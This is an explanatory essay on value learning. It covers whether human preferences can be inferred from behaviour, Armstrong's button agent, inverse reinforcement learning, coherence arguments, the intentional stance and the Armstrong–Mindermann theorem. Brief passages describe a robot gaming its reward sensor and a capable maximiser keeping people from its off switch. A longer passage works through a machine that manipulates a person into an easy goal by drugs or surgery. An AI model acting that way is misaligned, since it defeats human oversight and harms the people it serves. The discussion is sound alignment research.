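# Whether human values are well defined, and when it makes sense to say that a system has preferences

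## The question and the terms it uses

People explain one another's behaviour in terms of what they want. Economists, decision theorists and AI researchers formalise this habit by describing a person, an animal or a program as maximising some quantity, which they try to infer from its behaviour. Several plans for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, assume that this method will work on people. It will work only if a person's values are definite enough for someone to find them. The more general question is what must be true of any system before it makes sense to say that it prefers one thing to another.

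In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) described a very simple agent that raises both difficulties. The agent, H, can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and only an outside observer can press a third, X. H starts by pressing B(0) every turn. If the observer presses X, H switches to B(1), and a second press switches it back. After a large number of turns, H shuts off. This is the complete program. Armstrong then asked what H's preferences are.

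He offered three answers, each a rule for giving H points. R(0) gives a point for each press of B(0), and R(1) gives a point for each press of B(1). R(2) gives a point for each press of B(0) when the observer has pressed X an even number of times (including zero), and for each press of B(1) when the number is odd. Suppose H runs for ten turns and the observer presses X once, after the fourth. H presses B(0) four times and then B(1) six times, so it scores 4 out of 10 under R(0), 6 under R(1), and 10 under R(2).

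Armstrong told a story for each rule. If H is pursuing R(0), pressing X is like coercive brain surgery, which overrides what H wanted. If H is pursuing R(1), pressing X frees H from annoying social obligations and lets it do what it wanted all along. If H is pursuing R(2), it never makes a mistake, and X only switches which button gives H pleasure, as a change of taste would. Someone who wished H well would need to know which story is true, and this can't be determined from H's program. If the first is true, they should leave X alone. If the second is true, they should press it once at the start and never again. If the third is true, it makes no difference what they do.

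A reader of Armstrong's post asked why these three rules should count as more natural than a constant, or than the total number of presses. The question is fair, because if H presses one button a turn, the total is the same whichever button it presses. H therefore maximises the total perfectly, and we can explain its behaviour without mentioning X.

Another commenter doubted that H has any preferences, and asked why the answer shouldn't be "None", since the framework does not apply. The commenter gave the example of a pen that leaves marks on paper until someone presses its button and the tip retracts, and asked what the pen's values are. The problem is that Armstrong's stories fit the pen easily too: it wants to write and the click stops it, or it wants to rest and the click lets it. Armstrong replied by asking what the requirements are for the framework to apply. He added that many human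 values, the ones people have not examined much, behave like H and its buttons. Random considerations sway them, and it is unclear whether those considerations have anything to do with value.

One commenter answered his question with two conditions. The first was that a reward function might matter for moral judgements about how to treat the system, which is probably irrelevant to a button presser. The second was that the system might work by predicting the consequences of its actions and picking the one that scores highest, as a chess computer does when it evaluates the board. H does not work like that, although a system that did could press the same buttons. The commenter thought that, outside those two cases, anything can be modelled as if it had a utility function, just as an earth-centred model of the solar system can be made to fit by adding enough epicycles, and that no reward function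 is then the true one. Another reader held that values are always a feature of the model. On this view, we use them when a system is too complicated to deal with directly, and a short program with known code doesn't need them. Armstrong said that his own solution would use the condition about predicting consequences.

### Policies, rewards, utilities, preferences and values

Elsewhere in the same discussion, a commenter described a man who says and believes he is going out to buy milk, but often comes home with sweets as well. This example can illustrate all the terms.

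His *policy* is a complete account of what he does in every situation he could meet, such as when the shop is open or shut, when the sweets are by the till or in a back aisle, and when he is alone or with someone he knows. It doesn't include his reasons for what he does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, defines a policy as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

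A *reward function* gives each situation and action a number, written r(s, a), and we suppose that the man is trying to make these numbers large over time. Buying milk when the fridge is empty might score 3, buying sweets 1, and going home with nothing −2. In the standard set-up he maximises the expected value of the whole stream,

r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where β, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the sweets bring on a toothache a week later that scores −5. With β at 0.9 per day the toothache counts for about −2.4 on the day of purchase, and he should leave the sweets on the shelf. With β at 0.7 it counts for about −0.4, and he should buy them. An observer who sees him buy the sweets cannot tell from that alone whether he cares little about next week or little about toothache.

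A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, or to each whole history of events, with higher numbers for what is preferred. Rawat and Rust, like many economists, use "reward" and "utility" for the same thing, but the two can differ. Rewards arrive step by step and add up, whereas a utility function may depend on the entire sequence. For example, it can score a man's year of shopping by whether he kept a promise he made in January.

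A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another that we attribute to a person or a system, such as ranking milk and sweets above milk alone. *Values* are what a person cares about or would endorse on reflection, and they may differ from what the person chooses. One commenter thought the case of the sweets was easy, because the man obviously wants both milk and sweets, and other people can notice this even if he doesn't. That seems right about his preferences, but it doesn't settle what his values are, because on reflection he might wish he didn't have the habit.

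### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer supplies the reward function, and training produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy, or a sample of it, and looks for the reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, introduced the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A typical procedure is to guess a reward function, compute how someone who maximised it would behave, compare the result with the record of what the person did, and adjust the guess until the two agree as closely as possible. The word "optimal" matters because the computation needs a rule for getting from a reward function to a policy, which Armstrong calls a *planner*, and the usual planner makes no mistakes,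 or only random ones.

A neighbouring field, imitation learning, takes the simpler approach of copying the behaviour, without assuming that anyone is rational. But a reward function should carry over to situations outside the recorded behaviour, which is the argument for finding one. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called it the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The largest published application, as far as Rawat and Rust know, is in Google Maps. Its engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 per cent on the engineers' measure of quality.

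Alignment researchers had a further reason to want machines to learn values from people. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) observes that coding values directly into a machine is very hard. This is so even for simple tasks, and Rawat and Rust cite the complaint that nobody knows what reward function would train a robot to scramble an egg. If a machine could learn values from people, nobody would have to write them down. If it could also tell a person's aims from their mistakes, it could serve those aims better than the person does. Rohin Shah made this point when he reposted Armstrong's essay in a series on value learning. He explained that a system must understand the systematic biases in human planning to do better than people at getting what they want, and that an obvious idea is to learn the biases and the reward together. Armstrong's essay argues that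 this cannot be done without more assumptions.

Current methods are less direct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's responses, and training moves the model towards those they rank higher. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes the result as a partial encoding of human values. In assistance games, a related proposal, the machine treats the person's utility function as unknown and estimates it as the two interact. Both approaches still depend on people having values or preferences that the rankings or estimates can describe. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the rewards such methods learn are generally not explicitly linked to any specific human value, so a reward function that predicts well may still not show which value, if any, lies behind a choice.

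### Not unique, empty, or inapplicable

Armstrong's essay opens with the claim that humans, like all agents, have no values unless one makes strong assumptions about their rationality. It then adds a different claim, that humans can have any values, depending on the assumptions. One reply in the discussion argued that the difference has no practical importance, because having no values amounts to the same thing as having values nobody can ever know. That may be true for an engineer who needs a target soon. But if the values exist and are hard to find, it makes sense to look for a better kind of evidence. If they do not exist, no evidence will help, and someone has to decide what the machine should aim at instead. Both claims are often confused with a third, that attributing preferences to a system is uninformative whatever the system does.

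An attribution is *not unique* when several incompatible ones fit all the evidence equally well. H under its three rules is an example, but it is so simple that it may seem contrived. A chess program is a better example, since nearly everyone will agree that it has goals of some kind. Suppose a program goes to great lengths to keep its bishops. Armstrong asked whether it intends to keep them, or wants to win and has a programming fault that makes it overvalue bishops. The moves could be the same either way. Spizzirri (2025) points out in *The Specification Trap* that a person's single choice between two options may express a deep ethical commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding of the options, and that the recorded choice is identical in every case.

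How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is for. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner may never recover an expert's reward function and still perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by that unknown function. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose, but it does harm when the machine is supposed to correct the expert or to act where the candidate reward functions disagree. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models, says a central limitation is still that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Armstrong's theorem raises the same kind of problem for people, since it shows that a person's whole policy is compatible with every reward function.

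One commenter thought that such arguments prove too much. By the same reasoning, nobody could know whether a man is bald, because no definition draws a sharp line between bald and not bald, yet we often do know. Likewise, a man can know that he went to the shop to buy milk, even though a theorist could contrive an explanation in which he went because he hates milk. Armstrong agreed that people make these judgements all the time, but he wanted to know how they do it and whether anyone could get a machine to do the same. The objection therefore does not refute the theorem. It does suggest that people use something besides the record of behaviour, and the obvious candidate is a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as rational or valuable that observation alone cannot supply.

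An attribution is *empty* when it would fit whatever the system did. The clearest case is a reward function that gives every action in every situation the same number. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) explains that no single experiment can rule it out, because under a constant reward every policy is as good as every other. A constant reward therefore fits the pen and its owner equally well. Emptiness is easy to confuse with non-uniqueness, and the constant reward is both empty and non-unique. R(2) is not unique, because other accounts also fit H's behaviour, but it isn't empty, because H would have refuted it by pressing B(0) after the observer pressed X. The looser claim that H maximises some reward function risks being empty if one may choose the function after seeing what H does.

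The proof that any behaviour maximises some utility function is relevant to this complaint, as are the attempts to answer it. These attempts either limit the *objects of preference* (the things a utility function may depend on) or require that mentioning a goal improve one's predictions.

Finally, the idea of preferences may be *inapplicable*, because the system is not the kind of thing that has any. The pen was an example of this, and some people make the same argument about human beings. A speaker in *A short dialogue on comparability of values*, a forum exchange, notes that people do not seem to meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions for having a utility function, and suggests doing without the words "want" and "prefer", at least to begin with. Spizzirri draws a similar conclusion from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic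 values have no common measure. If Berlin is right, the number that an assistance game is meant to estimate does not exist, so more data will not help.

These arguments about people are weaker than the one about the pen. A woman who cannot rank liberty against equality lacks a utility function that covers everything, but she may still have many preferences, such as tea over coffee and peace over war. So one term can apply to a system when another doesn't. For people and language models, whether a term applies depends partly on evidence about whether their choices stay the same when someone rewords the question, and whether anything inside them represents a goal and guides what they do. Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does. His proposal would make the pen's case a matter of evidence too, since treating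 a pen as an agent doesn't improve anyone's predictions about it.

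## Why any behaviour can be described as maximising something

We can describe any system as a perfect maximiser by defining a score based on what it does. For each situation the system could meet, including everything that has happened up to then, the action it would take scores 1 and every other action scores 0. The system then gets the highest possible score at every step, and anything that behaved differently would score less.

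A retractable pen is a good test because few people think it wants anything. Suppose the tip starts extended, each click retracts or extends it, and on each turn someone may or may not draw the pen across a page.

| Clicks so far | Drawn across the page? | What the pen does | Utility of a mark | Utility of no mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Yes | Leaves a mark | 1 | 0 |
| Even | No | Leaves no mark | 0 | 1 |
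| Odd | Yes | Leaves no mark | 0 | 1 |
| Odd | No | Leaves no mark | 0 | 1 |

Over ten turns the pen scores 10 out of 10. But the two utility columns hold the same information as the column before them, and we could fill them in only because we already knew what the pen does. We can't use the utility function to predict what will happen when the ink runs out; we have to watch a dry pen and then add a row.

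Four situations with two possible outputs each make sixteen possible pens, including one that writes only with its tip in and one that marks the page without touching it. The recipe gives each pen its own utility function, which that pen maximises. Learning that a pen maximises one of these functions therefore rules out none of the pens. If we learned which function it maximises, we would know how it behaves in every situation, but only because the function is the pen's table of behaviour written in ones and zeros.

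For systems that can stop early, the recipe needs an extra rule that any departure from the system's behaviour forfeits all later points. Suppose a program's fifth action is to switch itself off, so it scores 5. Without the rule, a rival that did something else on turn five, and then did whatever the original would have done from there, could run to turn ten and score 9. With the rule, the rival scores 4, and the original again has the highest possible score.

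A constant utility function, like the constant reward described earlier, also fits any behaviour. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), which defines agency within causal models, notes that treating a system as maximising a constant function makes no false predictions, but no "non-vacuous predictions" either. Under a constant function, the pen scores the same as its fifteen alternatives, while under its own table it scores higher than all of them.

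### The twitching robot

The recipe matters for AI because of an argument that rational AI systems could be dangerous. Coherence arguments are meant to show that people whose preferences break the rules of expected utility theory will accept trades that leave them worse off. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. This person would pay a little to swap the apple for a quince, then the quince for a pear, then the pear for an apple, ending up with an apple and less money. According to these arguments, anyone who avoids all such losses must be maximising expected utility, which means choosing the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Some people concluded that a very capable AI would avoid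 these losses, and would therefore be a maximiser with goals that might conflict with ours.

Rohin Shah's counterexample is a robot that just twitches. Nothing in it calculates utilities, and its motors could be driven by a random number generator. The recipe gives 1 to each twitch at the moment the robot makes it and 0 to anything else it might have done, so the robot perfectly maximises this utility function. A robot that tries to twitch as much as possible is different. It could be dangerous if it were capable enough, since it would have a reason to secure its power supply and keep people away from the off switch. Shah's robot does neither, and if it breaks down, the recipe gives 1 to breaking down at that moment.

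The same defence works for the person with the fruit, who may have wanted to trade in a circle if utility can depend on the whole history. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this to paying to fly to Paris and then paying to fly home. The traveller has paid the airline twice and ended up where they started, but they wanted a trip to Paris. Coherence arguments are compatible with such preferences because they assume nothing about what a person may care about.

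### Light and the quickest path

Physicists also describe things as maximising or minimising a quantity, and their descriptions are often very informative. In the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat proposed that light travels between two points by the path that takes the least time. If we define utility as minus the travel time, light maximises utility. Light travels about 1.33 times faster in air than in water, so a ray that meets the surface of a pond at 45° to the vertical should bend to about 32°. For a block of glass, where the ratio is about 1.5, the answer is 28°. (Strictly, the principle requires only that small changes to the path make almost no difference to the time, and off some curved mirrors light takes a slower path than its neighbours.)

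This utility function is a single rule that we can apply to materials we have never tested, and a ray that bent to 40° in the pond would refute it. But we don't conclude that light wants to arrive early, because Snell's law gives the same angles from light's speeds on either side of the surface, without referring to where the light ends up. So a maximising description can make good predictions and still give us no reason to attribute preferences. The pen's table doesn't even make predictions beyond the behaviour we put into it.

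### The argument that such descriptions are empty

We can now state the argument in full:

1. Any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories.
2. A description that is true of everything distinguishes nothing.
3. So the statement that a system maximises a utility function is uninformative.

The recipe proves that any behaviour can be described as maximising something, provided that the utility function can depend on whole histories, including actions. It fails if the function can depend only on snapshots of the world. Grace accepts the claim but thinks it is incomplete. In her view, coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs a system actually has, so an observer can't show that a system is coherent just by making up a utility function that fits its behaviour.

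Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 for a membership with morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. Some utility function fits everything it did, such as one that values only agreeing to offers. But if the program wants its user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

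This reply depends on the program having internal preferences, separate from its behaviour. To make that plausible, Grace imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the evening. The other couple is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the quarrelling couple to eventually agree and drive off. The example shows that a short record of behaviour can hide an important difference, but not that a whole policy can, because the two couples would behave differently later, or if someone knocked on the window and asked.

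Richard Ngo made a related objection in the comments on Grace's essay. He noted that she explained an internal preference as a tendency to act in favour of certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again a fact about behaviour. He thought that nobody yet knows what it means for a real system to be a maximiser in any richer sense. He compared the idea to health points in computer games. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about the points, such as that having more is always good. Real people also die if they take enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points.

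Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that it would be a great advance if someone proved that a rational doctor, deciding whom to treat first, must act as though patients had health points. Ngo agreed that the idea might help with that decision, and compared it to the way economists use utility. But he thought it would mislead someone designing an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells and metabolic pathways. He believes people who design AI by reasoning about utilities make the same mistake. His objection doesn't refute the emptiness argument, but it suggests that an answer would need to explain what goals consist of inside a system.

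Grace also disputes the claim that a description true of everything can't distinguish one thing from another. A description can be compatible with every behaviour and still be informative, because it can make some behaviours much likelier than others. For example, the statement that a coin is fair is compatible with ten heads in a row, but it gives that result a chance of only 1 in 1,024.

She is right about descriptions in general, but whether that helps here depends on which utility functions we expect to find. Suppose we fill in the pen's two utility columns with random numbers drawn independently from the same range. In each situation, a mark is as likely to have the higher utility as no mark, so each of the sixteen pens has a 1 in 16 chance of being the best. We would have given the same odds without considering utility. To make a forecast, we have to expect some functions more than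 others, such as simple ones, or ones that concern money rather than an exact series of twitches.

Shah said much the same in reply to Grace. If we assume that a system cares about things, and that those things are probably simple, the argument from coherence works, but then we have assumed from the start that the system has goals. That assumption may still be a good one. Grace thinks that AI systems with anything like preferences will probably begin by caring about normal things such as money, points and clicks, and that designers, selection and competition will all tend to remove waste. Training that scores later results will also penalise a system that pays to end up where it started. But these are claims about how people build AI, and they could be false of a particular system. Shah thought on balance that superintelligent systems would care about things. He was less sure about expert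 systems, which follow rules written by specialists, and about GPT-3, then a leading language model.

The two largely agreed after separating two senses of having goals. A system *weakly* has goals if it sometimes takes some aspect of outcomes into account in its decisions. It *strongly* has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Both thought that coherence gives a system with weak goals some reason to develop strong ones, and that mathematics alone cannot show that an intelligent system has even weak goals. Neither knew how strong this pressure is. Grace observed that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. According to AI Impacts, the pressure can work on a system from within only if the system can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make it a priority, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences.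 Neither the pen nor the twitching robot meets any of these conditions.

Ronny Fernandez called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection. Everything maximises some utility function, but predicting things that way is seldom a good idea. Someone could work out a chess program's next move from its source code with pencil and paper, but they would usually do better to ask what they would play if they were trying to win. But a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot as well as one that models the whole world and searches for the action with the highest utility, and it is much shorter. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed when the shortest program that predicts it treats it as a maximiser, and that it seems goal-directed to us when treating it as a maximiser is our best way to predict it.

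Shah objected that this definition is too broad. For many people, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. Fernandez replied that he wanted the definition to cover mice too, which have goals but aren't dangerous, and that the danger grows with the power of the optimiser in the best model. This answers the point about danger, but whether a laptop has goals would still depend on how much its owner knows about engineering. The version based on the shortest program avoids that problem, though it depends on the choice of programming language, but only by a fixed amount.

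None of these replies makes it informative to say only that a system maximises a utility function. Fernandez replaces that statement with a claim about which model predicts best, and Grace adds assumptions about what is inside the system or which functions are likely. These claims are informative because they could be false of a pen.

### Attributing goals and beliefs together

So far the observer has chosen only the utility function. In ordinary life we also attribute beliefs. A man who walks into a lamp-post probably didn't want to hit it, but believed the way was clear. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) works out what happens when an observer may choose both the utility function and the beliefs, and a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), gives the proofs.

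In one thought experiment, a theorist studies a robot that someone else designed. At each step the robot takes one of a finite set of actions and receives one of a finite set of sensor readings. The theorist knows the robot's whole policy, which may involve chance, and wants to know whether the robot behaves as though it were trying to achieve something.

To answer this, the theorist invents a *teleo-environment*, an imaginary world that takes in the robot's actions and returns sensor readings, together with a signal that the robot never sees. At each step the signal is either "success" or "nothing", and the attributed goal is to maximise the probability of at least one success. If no other policy has a better chance than the robot's in that world, the theorist may treat the robot as believing that it lives there and wanting success as the signal defines it. The imaginary world need not resemble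 the real one. A robot that turns left at every junction might believe that there is an apple down the left-hand passage, or a trap down the right.

McGregor and colleagues show that every system has such a reading. The easiest way to see this is to consider what they call the doom environment, where every policy has zero probability of success. All policies therefore tie for best, as they do with the constant utility function. If we interpret a pen as believing it is in this environment, then whatever it does is rational.

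A stricter test is whether some teleo-environment makes the policy *uniquely* best, so that the theorist could work out everything the robot does from its goals and beliefs. The policies that pass are exactly the deterministic ones, which always do the same thing after the same history.

To show that every deterministic policy passes, McGregor and colleagues construct a world that tests for that policy. At each step the sensor reading is random and the robot has a ¾ chance of success. This continues as long as the robot follows the policy, but after one wrong action the world turns into the doom environment. A robot that follows the policy will eventually succeed with probability 1. One that always goes wrong on its first action gets a single chance, and fails with probability ¼. One that first goes wrong on its third action gets three chances, and fails with probability 1/64. Any departure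 from the policy lowers the chance of success, so the policy is the only optimal one. The construction is another form of the pen's table, using a belief that any other action makes later success impossible.

Random policies fail the test because they are mixtures of other policies. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go left or right, and going left succeeds with probability 0.6 and going right with probability 0.4. Tossing the coin succeeds with probability 0.5, so the robot would do better to go left every time. If both directions were equally good, tossing the coin would do no better than always going left or always going right, so it still wouldn't be the only best policy. The twitching robot therefore passes the test if its twitches come from a fixed list and fails if they are truly random, but this difference has little to do with whether it wants anything.

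The result assumes that we compare the robot's policy with every possible policy. McGregor and colleagues also consider a driver who wants to take the second exit from a motorway but has no memory, so all the exits look alike to him. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never does, he misses the second. He does best by turning off with probability ½ at each exit, which succeeds one time in four, and no other policy available to a driver without memory does as well.

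Requiring beliefs to change sensibly as evidence arrives does not exclude any of the sillier readings, as long as the robot has no limits on its memory or other abilities. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a reading is permissible at one step, a suitably updated version is permissible at the next. The update follows Bayes' rule, but the robot always assumes it has not yet succeeded. Suppose the robot has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at once and entering room X, and otherwise fails and enters room Y. It cannot tell the rooms apart. In X it would need action A to succeed again, and in Y it needs action B to succeed. It should choose B even though it is probably in X, because if it is in X it has already succeeded.

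McGregor and colleagues describe their result about deterministic policies as, in a sense, a no-go theorem. If being an agent means being the best possible policy for some goal, we cannot identify agents by looking for something special in their behaviour. They regard the many possible interpretations as a strength because, following Dennett, they treat the intentional stance as the observer's choice. But two teleo-environments that specify the same policy may have almost nothing in common, which gives the observer far more freedom than classical utility theory, which starts from a person's preferences and lets the utility functions that fit them differ only in scale and zero point.

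They admit that the framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, because it does not show which reading is better or more natural, or for which systems the intentional stance is worth taking. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes that any other action would make it fail. They suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what real agents can remember and compute, which they say they have only begun to study.

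## Why a person's behaviour fits every reward function

The recipe for the pen treats whatever a system does as perfect. But people forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge risks, so anyone who wants to help them has to decide which of their choices are mistakes. Armstrong's machine H is an example of how this can be hard even when we know the whole program. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved more generally that if we assume nothing about how well a person pursues their aims, every reward function fits everything they do.

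Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, represents the person's aims. The planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, contains all their skill, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if

p(R) = π

which means that someone with those aims, and that way of pursuing them, would do exactly what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so the difficulty can't come from having too little data.

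Take a man who always chooses chocolate when someone offers him chocolate or fruit. At least four compatible pairs come to mind:

| Story | What the planner does | Reward for chocolate | Reward for fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is rational and likes chocolate | Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | −1 |
| He is anti-rational and dislikes chocolate | Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 |
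| He is weak-willed and wants fruit | Picks the sweetest option, whatever the rewards | −0.5 | 1 |
| He is indifferent and simply built this way | Picks chocolate, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

A host who wants to treat him well should serve chocolate if he is rational, fruit if he is anti-rational or weak-willed, and either if he is indifferent.

The important half of Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it is given. The other half is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function, which is true by definition. The man's behaviour therefore rules out a planner that always picks fruit, but it doesn't rule out any reward function.

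The planner in this proof ignores the reward function, but a small case shows that the result doesn't depend on this. Suppose that the man prefers chocolate, prefers fruit or is indifferent, and that his policy is either always to take chocolate or always to take fruit. A planner assigns one of the two policies to each of the three reward functions, so there are eight planners and 24 pairs of a planner and a reward function. Twelve of the pairs produce the policy of always taking chocolate, four for each reward function, and only one planner in each group of four ignores the rewards. An observer who started by giving all 24 pairs equal weight would put the chance that the man prefers chocolate at one in three, both before and after learning his whole policy.

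To learn anything about what a person wants, the observer must assume from the start that some planners are more likely than others. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

### Why watching for longer does not help

Some of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning would remain even if people were perfectly rational. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour fixes the reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential", even when the observer knows the planner. For example, we could give a shopper five extra points of reward for entering the shop and take them back when he leaves, adjusting for discounting. These changes cancel out whatever he buys, so they don't affect which policy is best.

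If a person always acts optimally, we can remove most of this ambiguity by watching him in enough different environments. For example, we can find out how much he likes chocolate by making him walk further and further for it. The scale and zero point of his reward function remain arbitrary, but they don't affect how he ranks anything.

This method fails if we don't know that the man is rational. Suppose he walks a mile for chocolate when there is fruit on the table. If he is rational, he must like chocolate more than he minds the walk. But an anti-rational man who hated both chocolate and walking would do the same, because he picks the worst option available. Observing more of his behaviour would not settle the question. The theorem shows that, for every reward function, some planner produces his full policy, which already covers every situation he could meet.

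Any pair of a planner p and a reward function R has an anti-rational counterpart. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that, given any reward function, does what p would do given its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R). If (p, R) is compatible with someone's behaviour, so is the reversed pair (−p, −R), which attributes the opposite aims to them. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning excludes the reversed pair by assuming that people are at least roughly rational.

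### The cost of acting on a guess

Suppose a machine must choose the man's snacks. Its *regret* is the difference between the reward he could have had and the reward he gets. If the machine serves chocolate and he values chocolate at −1 and fruit at 1, its regret is 2, the largest possible. If it serves fruit and his values are the other way round, its regret is also 2.

Tossing a coin is safer. The man gets 1 half the time and −1 half the time, which averages 0 when he could have had 1, so the expected regret is 1 whichever he prefers. No other method has a smaller worst-case expected regret. If the machine serves chocolate with probability q, its expected regret is 2q if he wants fruit and 2(1 − q) if he wants chocolate. These add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more.

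Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved the general version in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, for a robot whose reward sensor may be faulty. Their example is a house robot that gets the highest possible reading by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits the sensor. If the sensor could be wrong in any way, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for doing something else, such as baking cakes, so it can't rule out that it should stand in the shower.

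Their proof pairs every reward function with its reverse, as in the snack example. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 over ten steps, and that under some reward function the best policy earns 9 and the worst earns 1. A policy that earns 7 has a regret of 2. Under the reversed function every score is subtracted from 10, so the best possible score is again 9 but this policy earns only 3, and its regret is 6. The two regrets add up to 8, which is the full gap between best and worst. The larger of the two is therefore always at least 4. In general, for any policy π,

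max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to people by treating a person's behaviour as a distorted signal of what they want.

The bound is for the worst case, and it assumes that no reward function has been ruled out. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that the man likes chocolate expects to lose only 0.1 by serving it. But the theorem implies that they can't have got this confidence from his behaviour alone.

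A machine that is unsure which reward function is right may also have a reason to change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine one that can take over someone's behaviour, through manipulative advertising, drugs or brain surgery, and make them pursue a goal that is very easy to achieve. The person's policy includes what they do after the takeover. Under one compatible pair, the new behaviour reflects what the person wants in their new circumstances. Under another, the machine has forced it on them. Suppose the person would score 60 out of 100 by their present aims if left alone, but after the takeover would score 58 by those aims and 100 by the new one. If the machine gives the first reading a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.9, the takeover has an expected score of 62.2, so the machine will go ahead.

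### Why simplicity does not settle it

Many theorems of this kind have little practical importance, because we don't normally treat all hypotheses as equally likely. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with 311, but we expect 10 because the rule is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this preference for simpler explanations, known as Occam's razor, does not pick out the right planner and reward function.

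They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. They then describe three pairs that are compatible with any policy and that nobody would accept as an account of a person. They call these pairs degenerate:

- An *indifferent* planner, which returns π whatever the rewards are, with a reward function that is zero everywhere.
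- A *greedy* planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. This is the pen's table again.
- An *anti-greedy* planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that table.

All three degenerate pairs are nearly as short as any compatible pair can be. Suppose the shortest program for the man's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Running the planner from any compatible pair on its reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do so might take 100 bits. So no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because adding the instruction would then give a program for the policy shorter than 1,000,000 bits. A degenerate pair needs only the program for the policy and perhaps 200 bits of wrapping, or 1,000,200 bits in total, so it is at most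 300 bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if converting a compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its reverse, adds at most c bits to the shortest program. Any ordinary language should meet this condition for a fairly small c, since the conversions need only simple operations, such as finding the largest number in a list or changing a sign. But one could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct account of the man and every other account is extremely long. There is no agreed definition that excludes such languages. This is a weakness in the proof, but it doesn't much help anyone looking for the man's preferences, because they would need to know those preferences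 before they could design the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a c-reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair, and every pair is within c bits of its reverse. They don't prove that the degenerate pairs are shorter than the pair we would consider correct. This matters because the usual way to turn simplicity into probability halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit. If the correct pair is the shortest and a degenerate pair is 300 bits longer, the degenerate pair is less likely by a factor of 2³⁰⁰.

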